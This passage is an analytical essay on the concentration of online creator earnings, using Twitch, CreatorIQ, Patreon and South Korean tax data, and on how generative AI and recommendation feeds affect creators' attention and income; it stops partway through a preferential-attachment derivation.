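Earnings on Patreon give only mixed support for the idea that selling an identity concentrates income. If it did, earnings should be most unequal in the kinds of work that depend most on a person. Podcasts, where the host matters a great deal, are the second most unequal category, but animation, which depends more on craft, is the most unequal. Music, comics and writing are more equal. Strauss and colleagues suggest that podcasts and animation offer new creators few ways to find an audience.

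Twitch's payments to streamers, leaked in October 2021, provide an older but much more complete record. According to Fortune (2021), the top streamer had received $9.6 million since August 2019, and the top ten together more than $50 million. The Wall Street Journal analysed almost 4.9 million accounts and found that the top 1% had received $529 million of the $889 million that Twitch paid out in 2021 up to September, or about 60%, according to MeinMMO's *How much money do “normal” Twitch streamers earn?* (2021). Half of all streamers had earned less than $28, and Twitch transfers money only once a streamer has earned $100. Just 0.06% had made more than $67,521, the median US household income.

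The 60% is so high partly because the records include almost everyone who earned anything. Only 5% of streamers had made more than $1,000 that year, according to Water & Music's *How much are artists really making on Twitch?* (2021), so the top 1% of streamers are the top fifth of those who did. But the leak leaves out sponsorship, merchandise and direct donations. Houssard (2023), who studied the 10,000 highest-paid streamers in the leak, found that top streamers were able to diversify their sources of revenue, so the gap in total income may be wider than the gap in payouts.

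### Money from brands

The most detailed figures on how sponsorship money is divided come from CreatorIQ, which sells software that brands use to run campaigns with creators. It added up the flat fees that some of its customers paid through the software. The top 10% of creators received 53% of the money in 2023, 60% in 2024 and 62% in 2025, while the top 1%'s share rose from 15% to 18% to 21%. Creators received an average of $11,400 in 2025. The median was $3,000, about the same as in 2023.

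If these numbers are yearly income, the top 1% averaged about $240,000 from these brands, the next 9% about $52,000 and everyone else about $4,800. CreatorIQ's blog presents them as yearly, but CreatorIQ's *Top 10% of Creators Earned 62% of Payments in 2025* (2026), a press release, calls the $11,400 an average per campaign. A creator who worked on five campaigns could have earned several times that in the year.

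Total payments grew by 59% in 2025 and the number of creators in campaigns grew by 183%, which would mean that average pay per creator fell by 44%. Yet CreatorIQ says that average pay rose. Perhaps many of the new participants received free products or commission instead of a flat fee, and so do not appear in the payment figures.

The sample also depends on who CreatorIQ's customers are. If a few large brands began to pay celebrities through the software, the top shares would rise even if nothing changed in the wider market. CreatorIQ found growth in both small and large payments, which could come from a split in what brands want, a change in its customers, or both.

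### Two answers from one tax agency

Tax returns in principle cover every kind of income. South Korea's tax agency created a business category for online creators in September 2019, and members of parliament have repeatedly asked for the figures. These vary greatly depending on who counts as a creator. Asia Economy's *Domestic YouTubers and BJs Earn 1 Trillion Won Annually* covers all 39,366 people who reported receipts from creating in 2022, and the top 10% of them took 76% of the money. Asia Economy's *Top 10% of YouTubers and BJs Earn Over 300 Million KRW Annually* uses the same agency's figures for the same year but covers 19,290 people who filed income tax returns as creators, and the top 10% of them took 45.7%.

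The smaller group probably leaves out many people who make videos as a sideline. The two totals must also cover different income, because half as many people reported a larger total, 1.45 trillion won (about $1 billion) against 1.14 trillion. The tax returns may include what filers earned from other work.

The series for all receipts starts in 2019, which Son covers in *Top 1% YouTubers, Average Earnings of 670 Million Won?*. Asia Economy's *Top 1% YouTubers Earned a Total of 243.8 Billion KRW Annually* gives the top earners' total for 2021. The recent figures for filers come from The Korea Times' *Top 1% of YouTubers earn nearly $1 mil. on average per year* (2025) for 2023, and from Asia Economy's *Everyone Is Becoming a YouTuber... Average Income Has Surpassed 70 Million Won* and Seo's *Average Annual Income per YouTuber Reaches 71 Million Won* (2026) for 2024. Some of the shares below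 come from dividing the totals or averages in these reports.

| Year | All with creator receipts | Top 10% | Top 1% | Filers whose business is creating | Top 10% | Top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,776 | 68% | 21% | – | – | – |
| 2020 | 20,756 | – | – | 9,449 | – | 14% |
| 2021 | 34,219 | – | 28% | 16,294 | 46% | – |
| 2022 | 39,366 | 76% | 29% | 19,290 | 46% | – |
| 2023 | – | – | – | 24,797 | 50% | 18% |
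| 2024 | – | – | – | 34,806 | 47% | 18% |

Creator earnings also look more concentrated after expenses. Asia Economy's *Quitting Job to Travel and Visit Famous Restaurants* reports that the top 1% of South Korean creators had 37.6% of business income, apparently what remains after costs, in 2021, compared with 28% of receipts. They kept about half of their receipts, while other creators kept about a third. The same article reports that the top 1% of singers had 76.9% of singers' business income and the top 1% of athletes had 49.6% of athletes', so income was less concentrated among creators than in either group.

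Tax data miss undeclared income. The first year had 2,776 returns, fewer than the estimated 3,400 Korean channels with more than 100,000 subscribers. The agency audited only 67 YouTubers between 2019 and early 2025. Stars who set up companies may also pay themselves a salary and drop out of the count of self-employed creators, which would understate earnings at the top.

### The extreme top is thinner than a power law predicts

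The top-share formula provides a check on whether these figures follow a power law. Under a pure power law, the top 1%'s share is the square of the top 10%'s share, because 1% is a tenth of a tenth. If the top 10% receive 62% of earnings, the top 1% should receive 0.62 × 0.62, or about 38%.

| Data | Top 10% | Top 1%, predicted | Top 1%, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| CreatorIQ, 2023 | 53% | 28% | 15% |
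| CreatorIQ, 2025 | 62% | 38% | 21% |
| South Korea, all receipts, 2022 | 76% | 58% | 29% |
| South Korea, filers, 2024 | 47% | 22% | 18% |

In every case, the top 1%'s actual share is lower than a power law predicts, and in three of the four it is about half the prediction. In CreatorIQ's 2025 figures, the next 9% of creators received 41% of the money, while a power law would have given them 24%. A power law fitted only to earnings within the top 10% has an α of about 2.9, which implies a much more equal distribution than the α of 2.3 that fits the top 10%'s share of the total.

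The highest Patreon earnings are also lower than a power law predicts. With α = 1.8 and roughly 6,800 YouTube-linked creators in the power-law range, the highest earner would be expected to make at least $1.5 million a month. The highest figure in any of the three years was $87,802. Strauss and colleagues also note that the very top earners fall below the fitted line on most platforms. The regression used to estimate missing earnings may understate a few top earners, but it is unlikely to do so by a factor of 17.

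On Twitch, α works out to about 1.8 between streamers who earned $120 and those who earned $1,000, and about 2.05 between $1,000 and $67,521. Twitch earnings therefore also become more equal towards the top, though the top remains much heavier than in CreatorIQ's payments.

Gaps in the records could explain some of the shortfall. CreatorIQ counts flat fees, so it would miss equity stakes in brands, and long contracts may never pass through its software. But South Korean tax returns cover all declared income, so if they also show a shortfall, missing records can't fully explain it unless stars there under-declare or use companies. Stars' earnings may also be limited because viewers like variety, language divides audiences, and one person can credibly promote only so many products.

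Estimating α from ordinary creators and extending the line upwards can therefore overstate the stars' share by a factor of about two. Rising concentration can also benefit creators below the very top. Between 2023 and 2025, the top 1% in CreatorIQ's data gained six percentage points of the total and the next 9% gained three, while the bottom 90% lost nine.

### The size of the middle tier

In the Influencer Marketing Factory's 2026 survey of US creators, 48.7% earned less than $10,000 a year, 45.6% earned between $10,000 and $100,000, and 5.7% earned more, according to Everything-PR's *Creator Pay Concentration Index* (2026). Some readers take the middle group as proof of a creator middle class, while Everything-PR uses the same numbers to argue that pay is concentrated.

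The survey's percentages don't show how concentrated income is, because they measure the share of creators in each group, not the share of income each group receives. Suppose the average is $5,000 in the lowest group and $35,000 in the middle one. If the top group averages $200,000, it receives 38% of all income. If it averages $500,000, it receives 61%. The survey's percentages would be the same in both cases. The middle group also spans a tenfold range, from a modest side income to a good salary.

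Surveys of creator earnings differ mostly because they reach different people. In a survey of over 3,000 creators by NeoReach, an influencer marketing company, more than half earned less than $15,000 and 5% earned more than $200,000, according to Creator Handbook. Those creators had 1.1 billion followers in total, or well over 300,000 each on average, so the sample leans towards successful people. In CreatorIQ's survey of 300 creators, the average income was $44,293 and 11% earned six figures. A sample of 300 will usually include only about three people from the top 1%.

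NeoReach also found that creators in their first year averaged less than $20,000, while those with at least four years' experience averaged over $100,000. People who earn little tend to leave, as in MacDonald's model, and those who remain are the successful ones, so a beginner can't expect to earn $100,000 just by staying for four years.

The gap between surveys and tax returns is largest in South Korea. The 1,000 creators in a government survey earned an average of 13.46 million won (a little over $9,000) from creating, according to Asia Economy's *Top Future Dream of Elementary Students*. Creators who filed tax returns averaged about 71 million won in 2024, more than five times as much. Half of the surveyed creators had fewer than 10,000 subscribers and only a third worked full time, whereas the filers had registered content creation as their main business.

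For this narrower group, the middle looks fairly stable. The number of creators with incomes above 100 million won (about $70,000) rose from 2,449 in 2021 to 4,011 in 2023, according to Net Influencer's *South Korea reports over 4000 high earning YouTubers*. The total number of filers grew nearly as fast, so the share earning that much rose from 15% to 16%. In 2024 the bottom half of filers received 17% of the income, an average of 24.6 million won each.

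American bank records look worse for small creators. In November 2024 Fortune reported that 0.20% of Bank of America's customers had income from creating, down from a peak of 0.25% in 2021. Excluding brand deals, their average monthly income from creating was a fifth of a typical full-time employee's pay. That average had risen for three years in a row, but it can rise simply because low earners quit. The bank thought brands were giving more of their deals to top creators, which fits CreatorIQ's figures for the same period.

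### Concentration was rising before AI tools spread

ChatGPT and the better tools for generating video and voices cannot have caused the concentration of creator earnings up to 2021, because OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and the other tools came later. In South Korea, the top 1% of creators' share of receipts rose from 21% in 2019 to 28% in 2021, and their share of business income rose from 28.8% to 37.6%. By 2021, 60% of Twitch's payments to streamers went to 1% of them.

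Part of the early rise in the top share in South Korea may come from growth in the number of people reporting creator income. That number rose twelvefold in two years, partly because the tax category was new, and adding many small earners raises the top share by itself. But the top 1% of singers also went from 60.1% to 76.9% of singers' business income over the same two years, so other causes may have affected entertainment as a whole. The pandemic is an obvious candidate, since it closed the venues where less famous singers earned their living.

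The later figures show no clear break in the trend. Among South Korean filers, the top 1%'s share stayed at 18% between 2023 and 2024 and the top 10%'s fell from 50% to 47%, although the number of filers grew by 40%. In CreatorIQ's payments, the top 10%'s share rose by seven percentage points in 2024 but only two in 2025, while the top 1%'s rose by three in each year. CreatorIQ's figures start in 2023, so they cannot show whether concentration was already rising as fast before the tools arrived. Two of the three Patreon dates are before ChatGPT's release, and the third is only 16 months after it.

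Other things changed in these years besides AI. Platforms relied more on recommendation algorithms, which Strauss and colleagues consider a plausible reason for the fall in α. In 2024, Twitch removed a $100,000 annual limit on its best split of subscription revenue. A streamer who moves from the standard 50% to 70% earns 40% more on that income, and this change helps those who already have many subscribers.

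The newest tax data also cover only 2024. The tools that creators use in late 2026 are far stronger, so AI could already be changing incomes in ways these figures don't show.

A longer series alone would not solve the problem. Koenig could compare towns with and without a television station, but nearly all creators get access to the same AI tools at about the same time. The closest substitute would be to compare work that the tools change a lot, such as animation, with work they change less, such as conversational podcasts. If AI raises concentration by making production cheaper, α should fall faster in animation after 2022 than before, and the change should be smaller in podcasts. Patreon's records sort creators by these categories, but so far the published estimates include only one date for this comparison.

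## What happens when content becomes cheap to make

Economists have compared work that AI changes a lot with work it changes little in the markets for illustrations, stock images and novels. Most of them measured output, attention or sales, not creators' income. Their results seem to conflict, since weaker creators caught up in some markets while newcomers crowded out existing creators in others.

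Cheap tools help less skilled creators make better work, but they also bring in many more rivals who take attention from everyone. Whether stars end up with a larger share of income depends on which creators the newcomers replace most easily and which can afford to continue with a smaller audience.

### One star and a thousand newcomers

Suppose viewers spend 1,500 hours a week on a platform, and each creator gets hours in proportion to her pull, a number for how strongly she attracts viewers. One star has a pull of 50, ten middle creators have 5 each and a hundred small creators have 0.5 each. Now 1,000 AI entrants arrive with a pull of only 0.1 each. Together they raise the total pull from 150 to 250, so every human creator loses 40% of her hours. The star still gets a third of the hours that go to humans, because the entrants took the same proportion from everyone.

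The balance changes if small creators quit. One who now gets three hours of viewing a week instead of five may decide that her videos are no longer worth the trouble. If all hundred quit, viewers spread those hours over everyone else. The star wins back 75 of the 200 hours she lost, and her share of the time spent on human creators rises to half, although she is still worse off than at the start.

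| Weekly hours | Star | Each middle creator | Each small creator | All AI entrants | Star's share of human attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 500 | 50 | 5 | 0 | 33% |
| AI entrants arrive | 300 | 30 | 3 | 600 | 33% |
| Small creators then quit | 375 | 37.5 | 0 | 750 | 50% |
| Middle creators quit instead | 375 | 0 | 3.75 | 750 | 50% |
| Nobody quits, but the star's followers ignore the entrants | 500 | 25 | 2.5 | 500 | 50% |
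| Nobody quits, and AI tools add 0.5 to each human's pull | 248 | 27 | 4.9 | 491 | 25% |

Middle creators might well be the ones to quit, because they need the income for rent, while small creators may be hobbyists who would post for nothing. The star's share would be the same, but the people who made a living on the platform would be gone.

Better tools have the opposite effect. An extra 0.5 of pull barely changes the star's total but doubles a small creator's. The small creator ends up with nearly as many hours as before the entrants came, while the star loses half of hers.

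Counting the AI entrants as creators would raise the top 1%'s share of attention, just as adding hobbyists does. The top 1% would grow from the star alone, with 33%, to the star and the ten middle creators, with 40%, even though every human had lost the same proportion of their attention.

The example also assumes that total viewing time is fixed. Entrants would do no harm if they attracted enough new viewing, but total hours would have to rise by two thirds to offset the viewing they take. Viewing hours have grown far more slowly than that.

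### Letting creators decide whether to stay

The example simply assumes that some people quit. Economists can instead work out who would, using a contest model that Gordon Tullock published in 1980. People spend effort to win a prize, and each person's chance of winning equals her share of the total effort. Here the prize is the audience's attention, and effort means the quality and quantity of what a creator posts. If a unit of effort costs her c, and everyone chooses the effort that leaves the most after costs, her share of attention is

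share = 1 − c × (n − 1) / (sum of all creators' costs)

where n is the number of creators. Anyone whose share comes out negative does better to stay away.

In an example with three creators whose costs are $1, $1.50 and $2, their shares of attention are 56%, 33% and 11%. An AI then enters with a cost of $1, the same as the best human's. The formula gives the weakest creator a share of −9%, so she leaves. The AI and the best human then get 43% each, and the middle creator gets 14%, less than half her earlier share. The best human also gets less attention than before, but her share of the attention going to humans rises from 56% to 75%.

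*Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a richer model of this contest. AI learns from human work, so it produces more when humans do, and any creator can give up her own work and post AI content at no cost. The creators with the highest production costs switch. As AI improves in the simulations, human creators as a group produce less and gain less, but the average remaining human does better because so many competitors have switched. If the number of creators grows much faster than the audience, all but a few very efficient creators switch to AI.

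The market may never settle. In one two-creator case, A adopts AI, so B makes less of her own work. A's AI then has less to learn from, so A goes back to making things by hand. B now adopts AI, A switches back to it, and the cycle never stops. Yao and colleagues found stable outcomes when they kept the costs of different topics separate.

The model was intended for frequent, low-effort posts on sites like TikTok and was thought less suitable for the arts. In the model, creators differ only in cost, and viewers don't care who made the content.

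### Why the middle might disappear

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, predict the loss of the middle tier more directly. In their model, each viewer values quality to some degree and picks the offer that leaves her best off. Human work gets rapidly more expensive as quality rises, while AI work is cheap up to a quality ceiling that it cannot exceed at any price.

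An example with invented numbers shows why a gap opens in the quality of work people buy. Suppose human work of quality q costs q²/2 dollars, AI work costs $1 at its maximum quality of 4, and prices equal costs. For a viewer who values each unit of quality at $6, the best human work has quality 6. It is worth $36 to her and costs $18, leaving her $18 better off. She chooses the AI work instead because it is worth $24 to her and costs $1, leaving her $23 better off. Only viewers who value a unit at more than about $7.74 choose human work, and they want a quality of at least 7.74. Nobody buys work of quality between 4 and 7.74, so anyone whose skill falls in that range has to use AI, improve a great deal or leave the market.

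Zhang and Zhang then simulated the change with 50 human creators, three AI models and 1,000 consumers. The market collapsed for a time because incomes fell faster than creators could learn new skills. The creators who survived had moved from technical work to ideas. But the simulation cannot show how many real creators will survive, because Zhang and Zhang chose settings that let some humans survive and not others. Their gap also depends on a fixed ceiling for AI. If AI keeps improving, the gap moves upwards and includes creators who were above it.

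For a person with a following, the weakest assumption is that all viewers judge quality the same way. A cook with 20,000 loyal followers may make videos of quality 5 and lose none of them to a rival whose videos are of quality 8.

Chen and Meng (2026) assume in *When AI Levels the Playing Field* that AI adds the same amount to every employee's output, whatever their skill. If a novice produces 2 units and an expert 10, an AI draft worth 5 units brings them to 7 and 15, so the expert goes from producing five times as much as the novice to about twice as much. This fits a customer support study they cite, in which AI raised novices' success rate by 35% and did nothing for the best staff. On harder work, though, AI can multiply skilled people's output and leave others worse off.

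Chen and Meng argue that when skill no longer sets people apart, money moves to whatever AI cannot supply, such as private data and distribution networks. A few firms own most of these assets, so pay can become more unequal even as performance becomes more equal. Pay can also become more equal. The outcome depends on whether AI is a cheap commodity or the private property of some firms, how concentrated the other assets are, and how much of their profit firms share with workers. Chen and Meng describe a mechanism and do not predict which outcome will follow.

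Their model doesn't include creators, but it suggests a way to understand their market. AI tools are cheap and nearly everyone can buy them, which favours equality. But a creator's distribution network is her existing audience, and audience sizes are far more unequal than editing skills. How well that audience protects her depends on whether followers leave for better videos, as in Rosen's theory, or stay with the creators their friends follow, as in Adler's.

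### Illustrators and comic artists on Pixiv

Pixiv is a Japanese site for art in the style of anime and manga, with more than 100 million registered users. In October 2022, Anlatan released the NovelAI image generator, which drew convincingly in this style for as little as $10 a month. It could not draw a character the same way twice, which hardly matters in a single illustration but spoils a comic, where clothes and hair have to match from panel to panel. By November, AI-generated work made up about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv and 4% of new comics.

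Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, used this difference to estimate how AI affected people who already posted there. They subtracted the change in comic artists' activity after the launch from the change in illustrators' activity, to cancel out anything affecting the whole site, such as the time of year. Uploads by the two groups had moved together in the months before the launch. The data covered about 675,000 illustrators and 60,000 comic artists, including the many amateurs whom other studies leave out.

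Illustrators uploaded 10.1% fewer posts after the launch, relative to comic artists. Bookmarks, which viewers use to save posts, fell by 28.5% to 32.4% per illustration. If both declines apply to new work, an average illustrator's new posts collected roughly 36% to 39% fewer bookmarks in total.

Competition with AI pictures seems to explain a good part of the lost attention. Most Pixiv posts are fan art based on franchises such as Pokémon or the game Genshin Impact. Kim and colleagues compared the number of AI posts in each franchise with the number of human posts made there earlier. Bookmarks fell most in the franchises with the highest ratio of AI posts to earlier human posts. Uploads also fell more in those franchises, but the difference could be due to chance. The illustrators most exposed to AI posts also stopped using some of the tags common on AI posts and began drawing characters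 from more franchises.

Most of the competition came from illustrators who joined after the launch, who made 89.5% of all AI posts. Fewer than 0.5% of established artists took up AI as their main tool. Newcomers who mainly used AI uploaded about 15 illustrations a month, while established illustrators uploaded 1.6. Viewers also bookmarked AI illustrations. Among work by established artists, AI illustrations collected 63 bookmarks a month in their first three months, compared with 75 for other illustrations.

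The gap in output seems to have narrowed. The most prolific 1% of illustrators, who had posted about 12 times a month or more, cut their uploads by about 15%, while the least prolific half raised theirs by 7%. Kim and colleagues guess that beginners used AI for sketches or finishing touches. But they ranked people by how often they posted, not by popularity. Someone who posts every day may have few followers, so the result does not show whether stars lost more attention than unknown artists.

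The study has other limits. Its sample ends in March 2023 because Pixiv restricted mass uploads and changed its filters for AI work that May, and six months is too short to see who eventually gives up. It measures output and attention, which are only indirect evidence about income. Some viewers may also have turned from illustrations to comics, which would make the illustrators' loss look larger than it was. Nobody could repeat the comparison today, because newer tools are much better at keeping a character consistent.

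### When artists withdraw in protest

A drop in uploads does not necessarily mean a drop in business. DeviantArt, another large art site, added an AI image generator in November 2022 and at first included every member's work in its training data by default. In *Hiding From Generative AI*, Lin (2024) followed artists whose work the site had featured. Digital artists who did not use AI posted 21% fewer works there over the period to December 2023, relative to makers of jewellery, dolls and woodwork.

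Many of the same artists also posted on Instagram, where they posted as much as before. They were still making art but no longer wanted to give it to DeviantArt. Lin found no evidence that AI pictures had drawn attention away from them. Lin also cites other researchers who found that artists on LOFTER, a third art site, cut their posts by 40% to 50% after the site introduced a generator. The fall continued after the site removed the generator.

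Upload counts therefore reflect both protest and competition, which makes them a poor guide to income. The fall in bookmarks on Pixiv is better evidence of competition, because viewers had no reason to protest against the artists they followed. DeviantArt's digital artists may have kept viewers' attention because Lin's sample included only artists good enough for the site to feature, or because the two sites attract different viewers.

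About 11% of the artists in Lin's sample adopted AI. Adopters who were already on the site when the generator arrived raised their output by 55% to 60%.

### Stock images and novels

Sales are a closer measure of income. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studied one of the largest sites selling stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses and journalists use. In December 2022 the site began accepting AI images if sellers labelled them, but for legal reasons it kept them out of some markets, such as those for pictures containing brand names. The study used those markets as the comparison.

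Where the site allowed AI images, the number of active sellers rose by 88%, while the number of sellers without AI images fell by about 23%. Total sales rose by 39%, but sales of images made without AI fell substantially. Any given image also became less likely to sell. All images on the site sell for the same price, so sellers without AI images could not respond by charging less.

The images that human artists still offered were better on average, which Goldberg and Lam take as a sign that weaker artists had left, as the contest models predict. Those models also predict that human creators will move into niche topics as AI gets stronger, but in the stock-image data, AI took over small markets almost completely. This is presumably because cheap production made it worthwhile to make images of subjects that few buyers wanted.

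Monthly e-book releases on Amazon rose from about 120,000 in late 2022 to about 300,000 in late 2025, according to *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, a US National Bureau of Economic Research summary of work by Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel. For their paper *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (2026), Reimers and Waldfogel ran AI-detection software on more than 50,000 books and detected AI text in over half of those released in 2025.

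Books containing AI text had far fewer readers than others, judging by their number of ratings. Some still found a moderate readership, and the gap narrowed each year. The least successful authors used AI most. About 10% of later releases by authors who had published before 2023 contained AI text, compared with more than 40% of releases by new authors. When the same author wrote books with and without AI, the AI books still did worse. The tools helped many people publish but did not make them as successful as established writers.

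Reimers and Waldfogel found no sign that the flood of new books drove out established authors, who released more books from 2024 onwards. They note the contrast with the studies of images. A likely reason is that readers who enjoy a novel can look for the author's next one, while buyers of stock photographs rarely know who took them.

Revenue may not keep pace with the number of books. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, matched 14,419 genre novels on Amazon, nearly all of them self-published, with daily sales up to June 2026. Over three years, the number of titles selling in a quarter grew 19-fold, while revenue grew 9-fold. These figures exaggerate the fall in revenue per title because the sample contains only books released since January 2023. It therefore started almost empty, and older titles that sell a few copies accumulate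 in it.

Comparing revenue from each book's pre-orders and first 90 days on sale avoids this problem. By this measure, novels released in 2025 earned less per book than those released in 2023 in six of eight genres. Among books with no detectable AI text, revenue per book fell in seven of the eight, so low-earning AI books alone cannot explain the drop. The exception was fantasy and horror, where AI use spread latest and least, and revenue per human-written book rose by 35%. This is consistent with AI causing the losses elsewhere, but genres differ in many other ways, and revenue per book rose in 2024 before it fell.

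An established author can therefore publish more books and earn less from each. Neither study reports whether the best-selling human authors fared better or worse than other human authors. Books with substantial AI text made up 20% of titles and earned 11% of revenue, but success among them was very uneven, and the best-selling one brought in $643,000 before Amazon's cut.

### Pay and freelance work

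There is less evidence on what artists earn. According to the research review in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), image generators significantly reduced employment and earnings among freelancers in artistic work, and high-quality freelancers suffered too. Someone who hires a freelancer to draw a logo wants the logo, so skill protects the freelancer less once a machine can make an acceptable one.

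Pay across artistic occupations as a whole has been steadier. Soon after ChatGPT's release, earnings in the artistic occupations most exposed to language models did not fall sharply relative to earnings in less exposed ones. Working hours changed more clearly than pay. But salaries adjust slowly, and employers can stop hiring or commissioning work long before they cut wages.

AI can also narrow the gap by making the best people's work worse. In *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, an experiment with professional illustrators, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) found that AI sped up early progress but greatly reduced how much further effort improved the work. Many of the professionals accepted lower final quality and spent less time. If the best people do this more than others, their lead shrinks even though nobody else has improved.

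### Where the strongest creators gained

In the study closest to the creator market, Jiaming Jiang, Kannan Srinivasan and Yan Huang compared music video creators on a popular Chinese platform who adopted AI with those who did not. Miller reports the results in *How Does GenAI Influence Creators?* Creators with few viewers posted more after adopting AI, and those with many viewers posted less. But only the creators who were already the most popular gained a larger audience, including for the videos they had made without AI, so the gap in audience between them and other creators widened.

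The researchers suggest that strong creators used the tools in more varied and complex ways, such as synthesising voices. In *Augmenting Minds Or Automating Skills?*, Huang, Jin and Li reached a similar conclusion from experiments with short fiction and songs, where AI opened up creative work to more people but amplified the differences between them. Chen and Meng allow for this multiplying effect on harder tasks.

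Audience size may also explain the music video results. Jiang and colleagues measured ability by how many viewers a creator had before adopting AI, so their "high-ability" creators already had large audiences. A creator with a large following could get more views from the same tool without being more skilled. The strongest creators also adopted AI late and by choice, perhaps when their channels were already growing, and the comparison with non-adopters may not fully correct for that.

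### People followed for who they are

The evidence of levelling is mostly about how much people produce. On Pixiv, beginners posted more and the most prolific artists posted less, and on the stock-image site anyone could enter. The evidence of crowding out is about attention and sales. Human illustrators lost bookmarks, photographers lost sales and novelists earned less per book. Both effects can occur in the same market, since a beginner who posts more pictures may still get fewer bookmarks for each.

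We can learn little from most of these markets about people whom audiences follow personally. The buyer of a stock photograph has no relationship with the photographer. Only about a quarter of the illustrations in the Pixiv study were original, and a fan who searches for Pikachu may not care who drew it. Goldberg and Lam found less crowding out for pictures of people, but they think the legal requirement for a model's permission set human work apart. Their finding is therefore not evidence that buyers wanted a particular person.

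On Pixiv, commercial illustrators, who linked most of their posts to sites where they sold subscriptions or books, cut their uploads by 14.3%, compared with 9.4% for other illustrators. The commercial illustrators are the most likely to have paying fans, so a following may not be enough to protect an artist. They may have cut back more because they watch the returns on each post more closely, which would mean that some were losing money.

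Novels are closer to the creator market because readers follow authors, but the author does not have to be a real person. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention a writer known as Coral Hart who reportedly released more than 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in a year and sold about 50,000 copies. They suggest that a pen name could build its own following and satisfy readers faster than a human author can, though they have no data to test this.

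Even if followers are loyal and ignore AI entrants, stars do not necessarily gain. In the example with 1,500 hours, suppose half of all human attention is loyal, and creators and entrants compete for the rest. If every creator has the same proportion of loyal viewers, human creators lose about 29% of their hours instead of 40%, and the star's share stays at a third.

The star's share of human attention changes only when loyalty depends on audience size. If 80% of her viewing is loyal, compared with 50% for middle creators and 20% for small ones, her share rises to 41%. If the percentages are reversed, with small creators at 80% and the star at 20%, her share falls to 25%. Human creators as a group keep the same number of hours in both cases.

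Followers could plausibly be more loyal to stars or to small creators. Adler's theory implies that stars have more loyal followers, because their fans can easily find other fans to talk to. But a creator with 300 viewers can answer every message, and her viewers may feel that they know her. None of these studies measured how loyalty varies with audience size.

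## How recommendation systems divide attention

A creator's followers make up only part of her audience. *Shorter Is Different* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that 90% of the videos people watch on Kuaishou, one of China's largest short-video apps, come from algorithmic recommendations. If such a system keeps sending viewers to the same few stars, cheap AI tools will do little for beginners. If it gives unknown creators a real chance to be seen, a flood of AI posts could take many of the views they would have received.

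### How a post finds its audience

When someone posts a reel (a short video) on Instagram, the app shows it to some of her followers and to a small group of other people who the software predicts will enjoy it. The reels that do best with this first group go to a slightly larger one, the best of those go to a larger one still, and so on, according to Instagram's *Helping creators of all sizes break through* (2025). The software measures how well a reel does by how long people watch, whether they finish it, and how often they like, share or comment.

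Platforms don't publish how many people see a new video at each stage. Zou and Xu (2026), in *After One-Click Video*, give illustrative numbers based on their work in the business, where Zou's team has made short videos for more than ten years. In their account, about 100 people see a newcomer's video first. If it does better than the average for similar videos, it goes to about 500 people, and then it spreads further, layer by layer. A video that fails at any layer stops there. Tech Brew (2020) described much the same process at TikTok, where the first small group saw the new video in between more popular ones.

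The software also chooses what each viewer sees. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) describes a very large platform where several systems first pick a few hundred candidates from billions of items. A ranking system then scores them, and a last step arranges the feed for variety and business goals. The score predicts the viewer's interest, and some signals count for more than others. On TikTok, finishing a long video counts for much more than living in the same country as its creator.

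A new post has no record of viewer responses, so its first score is little more than a guess. The platform improves the guess by showing the post to some viewers who may not like it. Since December 2024, creators on Instagram have been able to run this test themselves with trial reels, which go first to people who don't follow them.

This makes creators' reach less predictable, as Instagram admits. A following still helps. TikTok (2023) says that follower count and past hits are not "direct factors" in its recommendations, but that accounts with more followers are likely to get more views. Fans probably also watch for longer and comment more, which would improve a video's early results.

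### Feeds built from followed accounts

TikTok's Following page contains only posts from accounts the user follows (Pew Research Center, 2024), while Instagram's main feed mixes followed accounts with recommended ones. In a pure following feed, a creator keeps her audience from one post to the next without having to pass a test each time, but a newcomer can reach strangers only if somebody shares her post.

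Attention can be very unequal on feeds that show posts from accounts a user follows. *Attention Inequality in Social Media* (2016) found that the top 1% of Twitter users got far more attention than the other 99% combined. The following feed may not have caused this inequality, since famous people already have fans when they join.

A simulation can separate the effect of the feed from the effect of post quality. In *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure on the Visibility*, Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 users who posted, read and reacted for 60 days. Each feed showed ten posts at a time, none more than three days old. Users reacted at random, so no post was better than any other, and only the way the feed chose posts could make one creator more visible than another. The Gini coefficients in the table measure how unequally each feed divided exposure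 among creators.

| How the feed chooses posts | Posts that anyone saw | Creators that anyone saw | Gini among creators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest first, from everyone | 38% | 100% | 0.27 |
| Most reactions first, from everyone | 2% | 51% | 0.73 |
| Posts that similar users liked | Nearly 100% | 100% | 0.24 |
| 60% from followed accounts, newest first | 93% | 100% | 0.33 |
| 60% from followed accounts, most reactions first | 75% | 100% | 0.72 |
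| Followed accounts, popularity and similar tastes combined | 98% | 100% | 0.42 |

Ranking by popularity made exposure very unequal whether or not the feed favoured followed accounts. When posts came from everyone, the creators with the most exposure were those whose posts happened to get early reactions, and the feed then showed those posts to more people, who reacted in turn. When the feed favoured followed accounts, most of the top creators already had many connections. This is close to Adler's theory of stardom, with the ranking rule in place of fans who want to follow whoever their friends follow.

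The good result for recommendations from similar users may not hold on real platforms. Morini and colleagues point out that these systems often favour popular items when they learn from real behaviour, because real tastes are not random.

### How much a feed explores

Strauss and colleagues use a simple model to connect a feed's design to the power-law exponent α. With probability γ, the exploration share, the next view goes to a creator chosen at random. Otherwise, each creator's chance of getting the view is proportional to the attention they already have, which is preferential attachment.

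Suppose that one creator joins and one view arrives at each step, so that after t steps there are t creators and t views. A creator with x views gains on average

γ/t + (1 − γ) · x/t

views per step. The first term is her chance of a random view, and the second is her share of the views that follow popularity. For a creator who joined at step j and started with nothing, the solution is

x = γ/(1 − γ) × [(t/j)^(1 − γ) − 1]

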